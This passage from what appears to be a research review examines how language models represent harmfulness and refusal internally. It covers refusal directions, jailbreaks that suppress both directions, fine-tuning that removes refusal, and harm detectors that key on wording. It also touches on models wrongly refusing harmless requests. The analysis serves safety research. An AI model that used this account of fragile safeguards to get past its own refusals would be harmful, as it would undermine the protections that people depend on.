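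Zhang and colleagues also found a large role for MLP layers. In their main Qwen model, these layers produced 73% of the shift that harm-related words caused along the shared direction, mostly from layer 18 of 32 onwards. The two studies point to different depths, but they used different models and asked different questions. Weights in the middle of a network could help identify a harmful request, and later layers could turn that information into a refusal, but neither study tested this explanation.

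*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) examined when these structures appear, using versions of OLMo-3 saved at different stages of training. The model's representation of moral content was almost complete by the end of pretraining, and post-training rotated it by about 40 degrees. The refusal direction changed much more. Its similarity to the nearest equivalent in the base model was only 0.155, though still about twice the level expected by chance. Post-training therefore seems to have built most of the refusal mechanism in this model. However, Joad and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kissane and colleagues, which found that base models already refuse a substantial number of requests, so refusal may have begun to develop before post-training in some models.

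In a further test on 42 pairs of requests, OLMo-3's refusals depended on a narrow signal of harm, while its moral judgements used much more of its moral knowledge. Llama's refusals used broader moral content, and the result for Qwen was unclear. The OLMo-3 result supports one part of the thin-layer view, that refusal is learned late and uses little of the model's knowledge. It doesn't show that refusal depends on how a request is worded, which is also part of the view.

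These studies also don't compare safety behaviour with capabilities. A skill such as arithmetic might also depend on a few directions or layers. If so, this dependence would be a general feature of these networks and could not explain why safety behaviour in particular was fragile.

### Recognising harm without refusing

When a harmful request is reworded, a model might fail to recognise the harm, or it might recognise the harm and still not refuse. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) observes that refusal rates cannot distinguish these two failures, even though they need different remedies. The first requires more or better safety data, while the second requires repairing the connection between recognising harm and refusing.

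*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found evidence of the second kind of failure. The paper examined the model's internal state at the last token of the user's message and at the last token of the chat template that follows it. When the model answered a harmful request, its state at the end of the message resembled its state for harmful requests that it refused, but by the end of the template it resembled its state for requests that it answered. Harmless requests that the model wrongly refused showed the reverse pattern, looking harmless at the end of the message and like refused requests at the end of the template. In Llama 2, the directions for harmfulness and refusal had a similarity of only about 0.1.

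To test whether the directions play different roles, Zhao and colleagues asked models whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" or "No" as the possible answers. Moving the internal state for a harmless request along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while moving it along the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No". The first result is good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects how the model judges a request.

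The second result is weaker. A reader of the researchers' online post asked whether answering "No" to this question counts as a refusal. The researchers replied that the refusal direction mostly makes the model produce words that mean refusal. "No" is such a word, so the direction could produce that answer even if the model's judgement had not changed.

Zhao and colleagues also report that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests barely changed its internal signal of harm. On Qwen2, a detector based on this signal identified 75% of harmful prompts that used persuasion, compared with 17.8% for a separate guard model. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) similarly finds that signals of harmfulness stay more distinct than signals of refusal during attacks spread over several messages. These results fit those of Uppaal and colleagues, whose models sometimes answered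 a prompt unsafely and then identified it as one that called for a limited answer.

However, *HARC* (2026) finds that jailbreaks can suppress both the harmfulness and the refusal directions before the reply begins. It proposes fine-tuning that links the two more closely.

A more serious problem is that a detector may seem to detect harm when it only detects typical wording. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained detectors on the internal activity of Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. The detectors were over 98% accurate on requests from the same datasets as their training examples, but they recognised between 0% and 43% of harmful requests from two other datasets. A simple program that counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the detectors on the original datasets.

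The researchers then replaced the harmful content of requests with harmless content but kept the sentence structure, for example turning a question about making a bomb into one about making bread. The detectors still labelled most of these requests as harmful, but their accuracy rose to between 83% and 100% when the researchers reworded them. The detectors also wrongly labelled 40% to 80% of the harmless XSTest requests as harmful, which suggests that they relied on alarming words as well as sentence patterns.

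This is strong evidence against trusting such detectors, but weaker evidence about what the models represent. A detector trained to separate harmful requests from ordinary instructions will use any difference between the two sets. Style may be the easiest difference to find, even if the model's internal activity also encodes whether a request is harmful.

The results from Zhao and colleagues are harder to explain by vocabulary alone. Harmless requests that models refuse often contain alarming words, yet the models' internal activity at the end of the user's message resembled their activity for other harmless requests. The experiment with "Certainly" and "No" also changed the model's answer about harm, which a detector that only reads internal activity cannot do. Models therefore probably represent harmfulness separately from the decision to refuse. It is less clear that this representation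 is stable under ordinary paraphrase, because the evidence for its robustness comes mainly from jailbreaks, fine-tuning and requests that the model handled wrongly.

If the representation does prove stable under rewording, the thin-layer view would be right that safety training had failed to connect it to the model's behaviour. If rewording weakens the representation, the problem would look less specific to safety training and more like the fading truth signal that Haller and colleagues found for factual statements.

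### The missing test of capability

No study has tested whether single words change task accuracy the way they change refusal, or whether they act through the same layers. In the nearest result, Zhang and colleagues moved one Qwen model's internal state along the shared direction and found that its GSM8K accuracy changed by at most 0.9 points. The direction evidently has little to do with arithmetic, but single words could still affect arithmetic through other directions.

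A fair comparison would use questions that a model answers correctly about as often as it responds as desired to the safety requests. Researchers would replace influential and uninfluential words with synonyms in both the questions and the requests, and the same judges would check that the meaning had not changed. Repeating the crossed design on the questions would then show whether different words also shift the model's internal state in a common direction before it answers, and which layers produce the shift.

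A harm-related word added to a prompt suggests a particular response, refusal, but a random word added to a mathematics problem doesn't suggest any particular answer, so the two are not closely comparable. A closer match would be a word that suggests a wrong answer, such as "Sydney" added to a question about the capital of Australia. If words like this changed factual answers as often as harm-related words changed whether models refused, sensitivity to single words would be a general weakness of these models rather than one introduced by safety training.
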